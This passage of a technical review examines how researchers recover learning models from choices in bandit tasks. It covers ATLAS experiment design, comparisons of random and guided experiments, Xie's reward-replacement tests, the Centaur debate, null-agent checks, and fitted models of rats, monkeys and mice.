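Here ℓii is the average log-likelihood of model i's simulated choices under model i itself, and ℓij is the average log-likelihood of those same choices under model j. The score is high when each model assigns its own choices a much higher probability than the other models do. For the two Q-learners at the start of this section, one choice contributes 0.24 to the score after four rewards and 0.002 after forty.

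Éltető and colleagues use this score to approximate expected information gain. The two usually rise together, but with two equally likely models the gain can never exceed one bit, which is enough to identify the correct model, whereas disagreement can grow without limit. In a large ensemble, a table could therefore score highly by repeatedly separating one unusual model from the rest while leaving the others tied. The runs that Éltető and colleagues illustrate avoid this problem because their ensembles have only two models.

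Even 100 trials with two arms allow about 10^60 tables, too many to score them all, so ATLAS starts from a random table and improves it. It goes through the entries in random order, flips each one, and keeps the change if the score rises. It stops when a complete pass brings no improvement. This search can get stuck on a table that isn't the best, so ATLAS repeats it from 128 random tables. It then rescores the finished tables on fresh simulations and runs the best one.

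Éltető and colleagues first tried the search on pairs of Q-learners that differed only in learning rate. For rates of 0.2 and 0.05, the best table rewarded one arm, then both, then only the other, then both again, and finally the first arm. The blocks changed roughly when the two agents' choice probabilities had become similar, as the example above suggests. For other pairs of rates, the search found the same pattern stretched or compressed in time.

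The tables also contained a few odd trials, such as a single missing reward in the middle of a rewarding block. One of these omissions appeared in all ten repetitions of the search. The search would have flipped the entry back if that had raised the score, so the omission must help to separate the agents, although a person designing a block schedule would probably not think of it.

### Three tests of the recovered model

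The full test used the two agents introduced in the first section, a Q-learner with α = 0.1 and β = 5 and the leaky actor-critic. Éltető and colleagues ran ATLAS eight times on each agent, for 100 cycles per run. They compared the resulting data with data from two kinds of schedule that did not depend on earlier results. In the random schedule, each entry of the reward table was 1 with probability one half. In the drifting schedule, each arm's reward probability followed its own random walk, as in an earlier rat experiment designed partly to support model discovery.

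For each dataset, they trained a new set of DisRNNs for ten times as long as the ones used to design experiments, and again chose the penalty by how well the networks predicted held-out data. They then compared the selected network with the generator in three ways.

The behavioural test measured how well the networks predicted the generator's choices in 1,296 new drifting-bandit experiments, which covered every combination of six starting probabilities for each arm, six drift speeds and six random seeds. Networks trained on 100 experiments designed by ATLAS predicted almost as well as those trained on 1,000 random ones. ATLAS's advantage over the same number of random experiments was statistically clear after 20 experiments for Q-learning and after 100 for the actor-critic. The test did not favour ATLAS, because the new experiments resembled the drifting schedule more than they resembled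 ATLAS's own tables.

*Graph.* Éltető and colleagues counted a bottleneck as open if its noise σ was below 0.5 and drew the graph of open connections. The network passed if this graph was isomorphic to the generator's, which is the arrow-for-arrow match described earlier. These are the numbers of experiments after which the graph was right in every run:

| Source of the experiments | Q-learning | Leaky actor-critic |
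|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 100 | 100 |
| Random schedule | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Drifting schedule | 1,000 | not reached |

The third test, approximate bisimulation, compares internal dynamics using the translation between internal states described earlier. Éltető and colleagues ran each system in place of the other for 32 trials and measured how far the translated states diverged from the real ones. For Q-learning, 100 ATLAS experiments gave about the same error as 500 random ones. For the actor-critic, ATLAS's error after 100 experiments was significantly lower than either alternative's.

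### How much the ATLAS result supports

ATLAS needed between a tenth and a fifth as many experiments as the random schedule across the three measures (the graph, the internal dynamics and prediction). It found the right graph in all eight runs, but that is a small sample. A method that found the right graph only 70% of the time would still succeed in all eight runs about one time in seventeen.

The bigger limitation is the choice of agents. The experiment used only two, each with one parameter setting and a fixed update rule without noise. The DisRNN had already been tested on both, and it recovers them well when data are plentiful. The experiment therefore shows that ATLAS reduces the data needed to recover agents that the DisRNN can already recover. It doesn't show how well ATLAS would recover an agent whose choices depend on several weak influences, which the information penalty tends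 to suppress. ATLAS would probably also return the wrong graph for the forgetting Q-learner, because that agent is observationally equivalent to one with a sparser graph.

Noisier choices would probably reduce the success rate. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models propose theories and design experiments for which two theories make different predictions. They tested it on simulated agents that chose between products using expert ratings. When the share of random responses rose from a half to three quarters, the squared error of the recovered theories rose from 0.011 to 0.029, even though the system chose its own experiments.

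The comparison with expert designs is also limited to one way of generating drifting rewards. A block schedule with well-timed reversals would be a stronger baseline, particularly as ATLAS found a similar schedule for its pairs of Q-learners. The drifting schedule can reveal the actor-critic's graph, because Miller and colleagues recovered it from 1,000 sessions on a drifting bandit, but it didn't do so in every run of the ATLAS comparison.

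Éltető and colleagues also tested a version of ATLAS that replaced the DisRNNs in the ensemble with ordinary recurrent networks of between 1 and 32 units, and used DisRNNs only to analyse the finished dataset. Over eight runs per agent, this version found the correct graph and matched the internal dynamics about as well as the original, with no statistically significant difference. It was slightly worse at predicting new experiments. Eight runs could easily miss a moderate difference, but there is little sign that choosing good experiments requires readable hypotheses. Disagreement between flexible models seems to be enough, and the readable model matters mainly for interpreting the final data.

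The same test casts some doubt on the importance of the block patterns, because the ordinary networks designed experiments that had far less structure over time but were nearly as useful. How ATLAS draws its ensemble didn't matter much either. Drawing networks uniformly or taking the best ones gave similar final results, and the uniform draw was ahead after 50 experiments.

Using ATLAS on a living subject would bring practical problems. Each cycle takes 30 to 60 minutes of computing on many machines. That could fit between an animal's daily sessions, but at one session a day, 100 sessions would take more than three months. ATLAS also pools all the experiments as if they came from one unchanging agent, but a mouse may learn differently in its hundredth session than in its first, and a schedule that reacts to earlier sessions could itself cause some of the change. Finally, ATLAS picks each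 experiment for its immediate value rather than planning a sequence, although it optimises all the trials within an experiment together.

### The case for random experiments

The opposite view is that scientists often learn more by choosing experiments at random. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman (2021) simulated communities of scientists who collected data, built theories and shared them. Random experiments led to better theories than experiments chosen to test the current ones. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method*, Dubova says the simulated scientists developed an "illusion of progress". Their theories led them to collect a narrower set of data, which then rarely contradicted those theories. Dubova adds that it is too early for real scientists to give up carefully designed experiments.

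Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, tested the idea on four synthetic agents based on models from psychology. The agents categorised objects, chose between gambles, named the ink colours of colour words and switched between tasks, but none played a bandit. A program fitted a logistic regression to an agent's responses, then repeatedly chose ten new experimental conditions and refitted the regression, for 50 rounds. Musslick and colleagues then measured how well the regression predicted the agent's responses under all possible conditions.

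One strategy picked the conditions on which two versions of the regression disagreed most, which is close to what ATLAS does. It led to worse predictions than picking conditions at random for all four agents, with an error about 39% higher for the categorising agent but only 1% higher for the gambling agent. Another strategy picked the conditions on which the current regression was likely to fail. Its predictions were better than those from random picking for the gambling agent and worse for the other three.

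Musslick and colleagues attribute the failures to narrow sampling, and plots of the chosen conditions do show the two strategies concentrating on small regions. But their statistics support this explanation less well. Picking the conditions on which the regression was least certain also produced much less varied responses than random sampling, yet the resulting predictions were as accurate for three of the four agents. They also cite a correlation of 0.51 between the final error and the variance of the responses, but a positive correlation means that more varied data went with larger errors, probably because the four agents differ in both.

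Misspecification, meaning that no version of the model can match the agent, is probably the more basic cause. A correct model can learn its parameters from a small region and still predict well elsewhere, but a logistic regression that can only approximate the agent will fit the region that supplies the data and fit the others less well. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, cite earlier findings that a mismatch between the conditions sampled and the conditions of interest amplifies a misspecified model's error, and show mathematically that this mismatch is not the error's only source. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that an optimal design relies on the model both to choose the experiment and to interpret the result.

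In a bandit task, the candidate models might all be Q-learners with different learning rates, while the real agent also perseverates. An optimised schedule would concentrate on reversals, where the candidates' predictions differ most. The agent would be slow to switch after each reversal, partly out of habit, and the experimenter would attribute this to a low learning rate. Further optimised experiments would make the estimate more precise without testing whether the agent repeats choices that bring no reward.

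Éltető and colleagues accept that a restrictive set of models can make guided experiments worse than random ones, so they widen the set. ATLAS trains new DisRNNs in every cycle, with structures ranging from very simple to very complicated, so the data can correct an early mistake about which variables exist. The result for ordinary recurrent networks fits this argument, since those networks are also flexible.

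The answer is reasonable, but the test of it was not very demanding. The DisRNN can represent both agents well, so the guided experiments were based on a nearly correct set of hypotheses, which is when they should outperform a random schedule. A harder test would use an agent that the networks can represent only crudely. Until someone runs that test, a sensible precaution is to use random or conventional schedules in some sessions and check whether the final model predicts behaviour in those sessions equally well.

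### Optimised experiments with people

Human subjects are a harder case, since every model of them is probably misspecified to some degree. Valentin and colleagues tested their three-armed designs on 326 people recruited online, about half of whom received the optimised probabilities and half the conventional ones. The optimised designs left less uncertainty about which model described each person, and they separated the parameters within each model better. But the two groups also gave different answers:

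| Best-fitting model | Optimised design | Conventional design |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay | 37% | 36% |
| Sticky | 45% | 14% |
| Latent-state | 18% | 51% |

People were assigned to groups at random, so the groups should have been similar. The conventional designs may have misclassified many people. These designs make more mistakes in simulations, but the simulations assume that one of the three models is correct. Valentin and colleagues also consider that people may adapt their strategy to the task and behave differently when rewards are certain. In that case, the optimised experiment gives a more confident answer about a different behaviour. To protect against this, they suggest choosing several high-scoring designs that differ from one another, or limiting the number of arms whose outcomes are certain.

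Godara, Callaway and Mattar (2026), in *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem*, found a clearer advantage for guided experiments in a related task. Their 1,400 participants predicted the next item in a sequence of zeros and ones. After each round, the researchers fitted a recurrent network to all the predictions so far and looked for the kind of sequence on which the network would do worst compared with an ideal learner. A new group of 100 people then predicted sequences of that kind. The method soon produced regular alternation, long stable stretches with rare switches, and sequences with occasional oddities. Networks trained on these data had a smaller worst-case error on other sequences than networks trained on data from randomly chosen sequences.

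The design of the comparison somewhat favours the guided method. Godara and colleagues ran the guided method only once, and the random alternatives were overlapping selections from just eight kinds of sequence. The randomly trained networks were tested on unfamiliar sequences that included the unusual ones the guided method had picked out, whereas the guided network's unfamiliar sequences were all random. However, the guided network also matched people's predictions more closely on two sequences that neither network had seen, despite having less data. Together with the ATLAS results, this suggests that guided experiments work best with a flexible model, while Musslick and colleagues' results show how badly they can do with a rigid one.

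### Changing more than the schedule

Some hypotheses are hard to separate with any schedule on a two-armed bandit, and a different task may help. A third arm shows which alternative an agent picks when it doesn't choose the arm it values most. Suppose the values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. A softmax agent with β = 5 picks the middle arm about seven times as often as the worst one, whereas an agent that usually picks the best arm but occasionally chooses at random picks the other two equally often. With two arms, there is only one alternative, so the experimenter has to compare trials with different values to tell these two agents apart.

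A third arm also makes the agent more complicated to recover, because the actor-critic's preferences then reduce to two variables instead of the one needed for two arms. The graph becomes larger, and the experiment probably needs more data.

Forced choices, in which the experimenter offers only one arm, produce histories that a free agent would almost never reach, such as the ten unrewarded choices in a row that separate ordinary from forgetting Q-learning. They might also resolve the earlier ambiguity between a mouse that slightly enjoys every visit to a port and one that merely tends to repeat its choices. If habits form only through free choices, a series of forced, unrewarded visits should make the port more attractive to the first mouse but not to the second. That assumption about habits would need its own test.

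The experimenter can also show the agent the reward the unchosen arm would have given. The task is then not strictly a bandit, but it keeps producing information about an arm after the agent stops choosing it. All agents on a given schedule see the same outcomes, whatever they choose.

Feedback about the unchosen arm can separate two kinds of bias in learning. An agent that learns faster from all good news should respond more strongly when the unchosen arm turns out better than expected, while an agent that favours evidence for its own decisions should respond more strongly when that arm turns out worse. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* uses this feedback to argue that people learn more from outcomes that support their current choice.

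Even this design doesn't remove the confusion with perseveration. Sugawara and Katahira also reanalysed the choices of 20 people who had seen the extra feedback. A model with a gradual choice trace and no such bias fitted those choices best.

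## Does a fitted model respond as the agent would?

Forced choices and extra feedback change what the agent experiences. Once a model predicts an agent well, a researcher can easily make such changes to the model instead, but the results apply to the agent only if the model reacts as the agent would. For example, suppose a researcher removes the rewards from a fitted network's input and its predictions hardly worsen. The agent may still have relied on its rewards, because the network may not react to their removal as the agent would.

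Xie (2026) tested whether a fitted model responds as the agent would in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, using two synthetic bandits with known generators, so the agent's true response was also known.

### Giving one agent another agent's rewards

The first bandit has four arms, whose average payoffs drift between 0 and 100 over 200 trials. The generator learns the arms' values by Q-learning and then gives each arm a score:

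score = w × (scaled value) + (1 − w) × s × (1 for the last arm chosen, 0 for the others)

The reward weight w sets how much the values count relative to habit. The sign s is +1 for agents that tend to repeat their last choice and −1 for agents that avoid it. On 90% of trials the agent chooses the arm with the highest score, and on the other 10% it chooses among all four at random. Unless arms tie for the highest score, the agent therefore chooses the highest-scoring arm with probability 92.5% and each of the others with probability 2.5%.

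Xie used seven weights from 0 to 1 and, at each one, trained three neural networks to predict the choices of 1,000 agents. The networks were a GRU (a type of recurrent network), a Transformer (which can draw directly on every earlier trial) and LLaMA (a language model with 70 billion parameters, which Xie fine-tuned on the choices). For comparison, Xie fitted a simple Rescorla–Wagner model with softmax choice, which here means Q-learning with no habit term and a single α and β for all the agents.

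Xie then took new agents, kept their recorded choices, and replaced each agent's rewards with another agent's full reward sequence. The fitted models, with their parameters unchanged, predicted each choice from the altered history. Running the generator on the same histories showed how the choice probabilities should have changed. For each trial, the response error is half the sum, over the four arms, of the absolute difference between the model's change in probability and the generator's.

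These are the results at w = 1, where the agents' choices depend only on learned values and random picks:

| Model | NLL with the agent's own rewards | Response error |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 0.36 | 0 |
| LLaMA | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| GRU | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Transformer | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Rescorla–Wagner | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The replacement raised the generator's own NLL by 2.07, but it raised the GRU's by 0.46, LLaMA's by 0.19 and the Transformer's by only 0.08. A researcher relying on the Transformer would conclude that rewards barely affected the agents' choices.

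All three networks predicted choices better than the Rescorla–Wagner model but matched the generator's changes less well. When the replacement changes the generator's favourite arm, one arm's probability falls by 0.9 and another's rises by 0.9, so a model whose predictions stayed the same would have an error of 0.9 on that trial. A rise of 2.07 in the NLL implies that the favourite changed on about 64% of trials, which would give such a model an average error of about 0.57. LLaMA's error was barely lower than that, and the Transformer's was slightly higher. The Rescorla–Wagner model had the lowest error of the four, but it was still less than a third below 0.57.

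### Why past choices can stand in for rewards

An agent that has picked the third arm on eight of its last nine trials almost certainly values that arm most. Earlier rewards produced those choices, so the choices carry much of the same information as the rewards. This is how the choice-repeating model in Palminteri's simulation could fit a learner well without using reward.

To measure how much, Xie trained separate networks without giving them the rewards. At w = 1, LLaMA's NLL rose only from 0.39 to 0.48, compared with 1.39 for guessing. These networks also beat four simple rules, including a fixed probability of repeating the last choice, so they had learned more than a tendency to repeat.

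In ordinary data, past choices and rewards favour the same arm, so training does little to teach a network which of them drives behaviour. Replacing the rewards makes the two favour different arms. The generator's predictions then follow the new rewards, while those of a network that relies on past choices change little. Such a network predicts the recorded choices far better than the generator does (an NLL of 0.59 for LLaMA against 2.42), because those choices were made in response to the original rewards. Ranking the models by their accuracy on the altered record would therefore put the generator last.

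In an experiment on a live agent, different rewards would lead to different choices, and those choices to further rewards. Xie's replay keeps the recorded choices fixed, including many that the agent would not have made under the new rewards. The new rewards also came from the other agent's choices, so a high payoff from the first arm may be assigned to a trial on which this agent chose the third. The training data included no such mismatched histories, which may account for some of the networks' weak response. Letting the model play the task, with rewards that depend on its own choices, would be closer to a live experiment.

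The size of the effect also depends on how the researcher changes the rewards, so no single number measures how much an agent depends on reward. Xie set every reward to 50, the starting value of every arm. The generator's values then never change, and each of the four arms keeps a probability of 25%. This raised the generator's NLL by 1.04. Another agent's rewards raised it about twice as much, because they make the generator give the wrong arm a high probability.

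### A different ranking in a second task

Xie's second task is a five-by-five grid in which neighbouring squares give similar rewards. The generator uses each reward to update its estimates for nearby squares, and also tends to choose squares close to its last one. Here w mixes these two tendencies.

At w = 1, replacing the rewards raised the generator's NLL by 1.50. The networks' NLLs again rose too little, by 0.72 for LLaMA, 0.43 for the GRU and 0.02 for the Transformer. But this time LLaMA had a lower NLL than the Rescorla–Wagner model (1.95 against 2.18) and a lower response error (0.37 against 0.49). Its response error was also lower at all the other weights above zero.

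A likely reason is that the Rescorla–Wagner model treats each square separately and can't generalise from one to its neighbours. In the four-armed task, it shares its update rule with the generator, so the first result doesn't show that simple cognitive models generally respond more faithfully than networks. Xie also tried neural networks as generators, but they reacted so weakly to rewards that the comparison wasn't very informative. LLaMA's results come from a single training run in each condition, so its exact place in the rankings is uncertain. Both tasks show that a model can predict well and still react much less than the agent it was fitted to.

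### Tied fits within the right model family

Xie also fitted the four-armed generator's own equations to each agent's first 150 trials, estimating the learning rate, w and s. Even with the right family of models, 85% to 97% of agents, depending on the true weight, had several parameter settings that fitted exactly equally well. The likelihood depends only on which arm has the highest score, so changing the parameters doesn't affect the fit if the same arms still score highest. The estimates of w that fitted about as well as the best one spanned a range of 0.44 on average when the true weight was 0.1, and 0.08 when it was 0.9.

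Such ties between fits don't affect ordinary prediction, but they can matter greatly when the task changes. Suppose the true weight is 1, and two fits both have w = 0.99, one with s = +1 and the other with s = −1. Habit affects these fits only when the best arms' values are within about 0.15 points of each other on the 100-point scale, so the two make the same predictions on almost every trial. If every reward is then set to 50, the arms' values become equal and only habit determines what each fit predicts. The first fit repeats its last choice with a probability of 92.5% and the second with a probability of 2.5%, while the true probability is 25%.

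Something like this probably happened in Xie's own fits. With another agent's rewards, the fitted models' NLL rose by 1.87 on average, close to the generator's rise of 2.06 for the same agents. With constant rewards, it rose by 1.58, while the generator's rose by 1.04.

### The dispute over Centaur

The same issues arise in an argument about Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, including many bandits. Psych-101 presents each person's session as text, and the model learns to predict the person's choices.

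On people it had not seen in training, Centaur had an average NLL of 0.44, against 0.56 for cognitive models designed for the individual tasks. It predicted better than those models in all but one experiment. Binz and colleagues conclude that one can discover models that capture human behaviour across many domains. They present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition and a guide for developing one.

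In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu (2025) argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in each person's sequence of choices. In their tests, Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models when the prompt contained no psychological task, and it did worse than them on other tasks when the choice history was missing. Their objection later led to the replacement experiments.

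In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding ran a similar test on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. Centaur beat the cognitive models on two of the four when it was given only past choices. It beat them on all four when the instructions were missing, and also when it was given a misleading instruction to always answer "J".

The misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict what a person did, and the rest of the text showed that the person had not always pressed J, so a good predictor should disregard the instruction. Liu and Ding also found that Centaur predicted best with the original text, so it does use some of what they removed.

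Binz and colleagues had not answered questions about this criticism when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, an article on the dispute. The most detailed response came from outside the original team. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on the same data and removed parts of the prompt step by step. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

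retention = (NLL of guessing − NLL after removal) / (NLL of guessing − NLL with the full prompt)

These are the averages over eight models and 27 experiments:

| What was left in the prompt | Retention |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Choices and sentence layout, with stimuli and outcomes blanked out | −0.12 |
| Choices and a list of the options | −0.26 |

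Oh and Gobet conclude that choice history alone isn't enough, and that the good results Xie and Zhu got from it hold for some sequential tasks but not on average. They also shuffled the order of earlier trials. The predictions hardly changed in a task with independent trials but did change in one where each question depended on the previous answer, as they should if the model uses the structure of the task.

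These results are good evidence that the models use the stimuli and outcomes. They don't show how well a model could predict from choices alone, because Oh and Gobet removed information from models that had been trained with it. A negative retention means that the models did worse than guessing, so the unfamiliar prompts must have harmed their predictions in some way beyond the loss of information. Retraining can give a very different result. By the same formula, Xie's LLaMA retained 92% of its advantage in the four-armed bandit when it was trained without rewards. Many of the 27 experiments show a new stimulus on each trial. A model trained only on choices would surely do much worse in those experiments, but only retraining could establish how much worse.

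The strongest form of the shortcut criticism, that these models ignore the task, therefore looks wrong. A narrower form still holds. In some sequential tasks the models can predict very well from past choices, so their accuracy on those tasks is little evidence of what else they have learned. Both sides have tested which parts of the text a model uses, but neither has compared the model's reaction to a change with people's reaction to the same change.

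Binz and colleagues have some evidence of that kind. Centaur's training data included no three-armed bandits, yet it predicted people's choices in one with a negative log-likelihood of 0.42, against 0.62 for LLaMA without the fine-tuning and 0.98 for a cognitive model. But Centaur was given each person's earlier choices, which could explain much of its accuracy. Their simulations are a harder test because the model's predictions follow from its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In a two-armed bandit, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, and both explored uncertain options to a similar degree. This is encouraging, though the simulations covered only three tasks and compared summary statistics, which quite different learning rules could share.

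*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects to the whole approach, arguing that Centaur proposes no mechanisms and is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Oh and Gobet largely accept this about their own models, which they say do not explain how a choice comes about. They suggest using the models to estimate how predictable behaviour is, as a benchmark for readable theories. Even this works only for the kinds of experiment the models were trained on. On those, all fourteen of their fine-tuned models beat the best model that had not been fine-tuned, but only three did so on 18 new experiments.

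Removing information from a model can still support a conclusion about people if the model predicts worse without it. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, had 591 people each perform several tasks, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from behaviour in another. The predictions improved only when that behaviour came from the same person, which shows that people carry some tendencies from task to task. A lack of improvement wouldn't have shown the opposite, because the model might have failed to learn the connection.

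### Explanations as answers to a set of questions

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and a standard analysis found spots that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks produce similar false findings, and it proposes a general account of what an explanation is. Although written for the internal workings of neural networks, the account applies equally well to models of behaviour.

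On this account, an explanation is a surrogate model that answers questions about a system. The researcher has to specify which questions matter and how much weight each one gets, which kinds of surrogate are allowed, and how to measure the error of an answer. A surrogate's quality is then its average error:

error of surrogate e = average over questions q of the distance between the system's answer to q and e's answer to q

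If one allowed surrogate has a lower error than all the others, the problem is identifiable. If several incompatible surrogates tie for the lowest error, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them rather than choosing one arbitrarily. If even the best surrogate has a high error, the list of allowed surrogates is too narrow.

A small example shows how explanations can tie. Suppose a system copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. Its output then always equals X. An explanation that includes only A predicts the output correctly for every input, as does one that includes only B and one that includes both. Preferring the simplest explanation still leaves the A-only and B-only explanations tied. Forcing each part to 1 in turn breaks the tie. When A is forced to 1, the system always outputs 1, but the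 B-only explanation still predicts an output equal to X, which is wrong when X is 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the A-only explanation in the same way, which leaves the explanation with both parts.

In this example, at least one surrogate's answers are exactly right on every question. When such a surrogate exists, adding questions can shorten the list of perfect surrogates but never lengthen it.

Testing whether a fitted model responds as a bandit agent would means comparing their choices after various histories, including some that an experimenter would have to force. An ordinary dataset covers only some of these histories. In Xie's four-armed task, LLaMA was better than the Rescorla–Wagner model at predicting the next choice in an ordinary record, but worse at predicting how the same agents would respond to replaced rewards. Which model is the better surrogate therefore depends on its intended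 use. No test based on choices can distinguish observationally equivalent agents, so the graph and bisimulation tests of ATLAS examine internal states instead.

### Testing the method on null agents

A practical check, modelled on the salmon, is to run the whole analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism in question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this with BERT, an early language model. Simple classifiers trained on the activity in any of BERT's layers could tell positive from negative film reviews much more accurately than guessing. But classifiers trained in the same way on 100 copies of BERT with random weights gave results that were not statistically distinguishable from the trained model's at any layer. Presumably, much of the information the classifiers used was already in the words of the reviews.

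A bandit researcher can do the same with simulated agents. Suppose a network fitted to mice suggests that they learn faster from rewards than from misses. The researcher simulates null agents that have a single learning rate and a gradual choice trace, and that repeat their choices as often as the mice do. Each null agent goes through the same fitting and analysis. The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of null agents with an effect at least as large) / (1 + number of null agents)

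With 20 null agents, p is 0.048 if none of them shows an effect as large as the observed one, and 0.095 if one does. A null agent that presses buttons at random would be too weak a comparison, because it lacks the perseveration that could produce a false difference in learning rates.

In Xie's results, deleting the rewards from the Transformer's input raised its NLL by 0.22 at w = 1 and by 0.26 for the null agent at w = 0, where rewards have no influence on choice. Without the null agent, the increase at w = 1 would look like modest evidence that those agents used their rewards. Deletion also shifts the position of every later choice in the input, which alone may worsen the predictions.

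### Ensembles of equally good fits

A null agent tests whether the method finds structure that isn't there. To find out what the data leave undetermined, van Aalst and colleagues recommend fitting models from different starting points and with different forms of equation or network, and collecting many that fit about equally well. The researcher then reports the range of the models' predictions for the change of interest, such as a planned intervention, instead of the parameter values of a single best fit.

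For example, an ensemble containing the two fits with opposite habits would predict a 2.5% to 92.5% chance of repeating the last choice under constant rewards, so the researcher would know that the data don't determine this probability. For most ordinary histories, the two fits would make almost identical predictions. Researchers can report the trade-off between learning rate and inverse temperature in the same way, as a range of predictions for a long run of misses.

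Disagreement within an ensemble is strong evidence that the data don't settle a prediction, but agreement, as with several copies of a DisRNN, may only reflect a shared bias. Xie's GRU, Transformer and LLaMA differ greatly in size and design, but all three reacted far too little to the new rewards in the four-armed task. In an ensemble of the three, the predictions would have agreed while understating the effect of rewards. The Rescorla–Wagner model's predictions could have revealed the problem, but its NLL was so much worse that a rule admitting only the best fits would have excluded it.

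A researcher can guard against this by first fitting the whole ensemble to synthetic agents that resemble the real subjects, and checking whether the agents' true responses fall within the range of its predictions. Xie recommends this kind of calibration for any method that removes or replaces a model's inputs. It can show that a method gives wrong answers before anyone relies on it, though it can't confirm that people use a particular mechanism.

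## What fitted models have found in people and animals

Researchers don't know what process generated a person's or animal's choices, but they can still test whether a fitted model predicts unseen choices, behaves realistically when it is simulated on the task, and predicts other measurements, such as response times or neural activity. They can also check whether two methods with different biases find the same structure in the same behaviour. If they do, that structure is less likely to come from either method's bias.

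### One rat, three models

Rats on a drifting two-armed bandit make a good test case because a strong handcrafted model already exists. Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody built it in 2018 by analysing a large set of rat sessions. Their model adds up three influences on choice. One favours recently rewarded choices and changes quickly, while another favours repeating past choices and changes more slowly. The third changes very slowly, and they call it the "gambler's fallacy", after the belief that a win is due after many losses. Each influence has its own latent variable, and none affects the others.

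Miller and colleagues fitted DisRNNs to 20 rats from this dataset, using four strengths of the complexity penalty λ. At λ = 0.003, the networks predicted held-out sessions about as well as the handcrafted model. At 0.001 they did slightly better, and matched a large conventional recurrent network. For one rat, the fitted networks looked like this:

| Penalty λ | Open latents | What they do |
|---|---|---|
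| 0.03 | 1 | mixes reward seeking and perseveration |
| 0.01 | 2 | a fast reward-seeking latent with some perseveration, and a slower, purely perseverative one |
| 0.003 | 3 | the same two, plus a very slow latent that changes how both of them update |

The two faster latents resemble the handcrafted model's first two components. The slowest has a similar timescale to that model's gambler's fallacy component but a different role. The handcrafted component only adds to the choice, whereas the network's slowest latent depends on reward and on the perseverative latent, and it alters the learning of the other two.

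With simulated agents, Miller and colleagues could find the right penalty, λ, because the largest value that still gave a near-best fit also gave the correct structure. With the rats, the fit was still improving at the smallest λ they tried, and their example uses the second-smallest.

Results from conventional networks also suggest that two variables are too few to describe the rats' behaviour. Adding a third unit to a two-unit network raised the typical probability it assigned to a rat's actual choice by 0.34 percentage points, and networks with twelve or more units gained about 0.5 points. For the simulated Q-learner and actor-critic, larger networks gained no more than 0.02 points. The extra structure in the rats' behaviour seems real, but it has a small effect on any single choice.

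Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, also found interactions, using a different method. They had a language model write and edit learning rules as computer programs, first to improve the fit and then to simplify them. On the rat task, the programs usually contained several learning systems that affected one another. Some served as targets for others, and some changed how strongly another system influenced choice.

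Both methods led to the conclusion that three independent components are too simple, but the resulting models differ. The programs give each learning system a separate value for each port, whereas the handcrafted model gives each system one left-right preference. The best-fitting programs beat the handcrafted model by only 0.5 percentage points, so many forms of interaction remain possible. The two projects share a task and several authors, so their agreement is not an independent replication.

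### What a miss does to a monkey's preferences

Ji-An and colleagues fitted their tiny networks to the choices of two monkeys (15,500 trials) and ten mice (67,009 trials) in reversal tasks, and to those of rats and mice in two-stage tasks. In every animal dataset, a tiny network predicted held-out choices better than any of the more than 30 classical models they tried. One or two units were usually enough, although the networks for some mice needed up to four in a harder two-stage task.

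Plots of preference change are straight lines for a forgetting Q-learner, but one monkey's were curved. This suggests that its learning rate depended on how strongly it already preferred an arm. After misses, the curves for the two arms also separated when preferences were strong. Ji-An and colleagues interpret this as perseveration that varies with the current preference.

In the two-unit network fitted to a monkey, an unrewarded choice moved the chosen arm's value towards the other arm's value, rather than towards zero as in ordinary Q-learning. An unrewarded choice of the less valued arm would therefore raise its value. Ji-An and colleagues tested this rule by adding it to a classical model. The resulting model predicted choices better than versions in which values fade to zero, and nearly as well as the two-unit network.

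This kind of test is useful because it checks whether a single feature of the network accounts for the better fit. But the choice right after an unrewarded one can't by itself support the new rule. Suppose the left arm's value is 0.8, the right arm's is 0.4, and a left choice goes unrewarded. If both values fade by a quarter, they become 0.6 and 0.3. If the left value instead moves a quarter of the way towards the right one, they become 0.7 and 0.4. The difference is 0.3 either way, so both rules predict the same next choice. Their predictions differ only after the left arm next gives a reward. With a learning rate of a quarter, the difference then grows to 0.475 if the unchosen value keeps fading, and to 0.375 if only the chosen value changes. The evidence for the monkeys' rule therefore has to come from longer sequences of trials.

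When a choice in the two-stage task led to its less likely state and earned a reward, several rats and mice moved towards indifference instead of forming a preference. None of the classical models predicted this. Animals that showed the effect more strongly tended to perform better (correlation 0.62), so it is probably not just an artefact of fitting.

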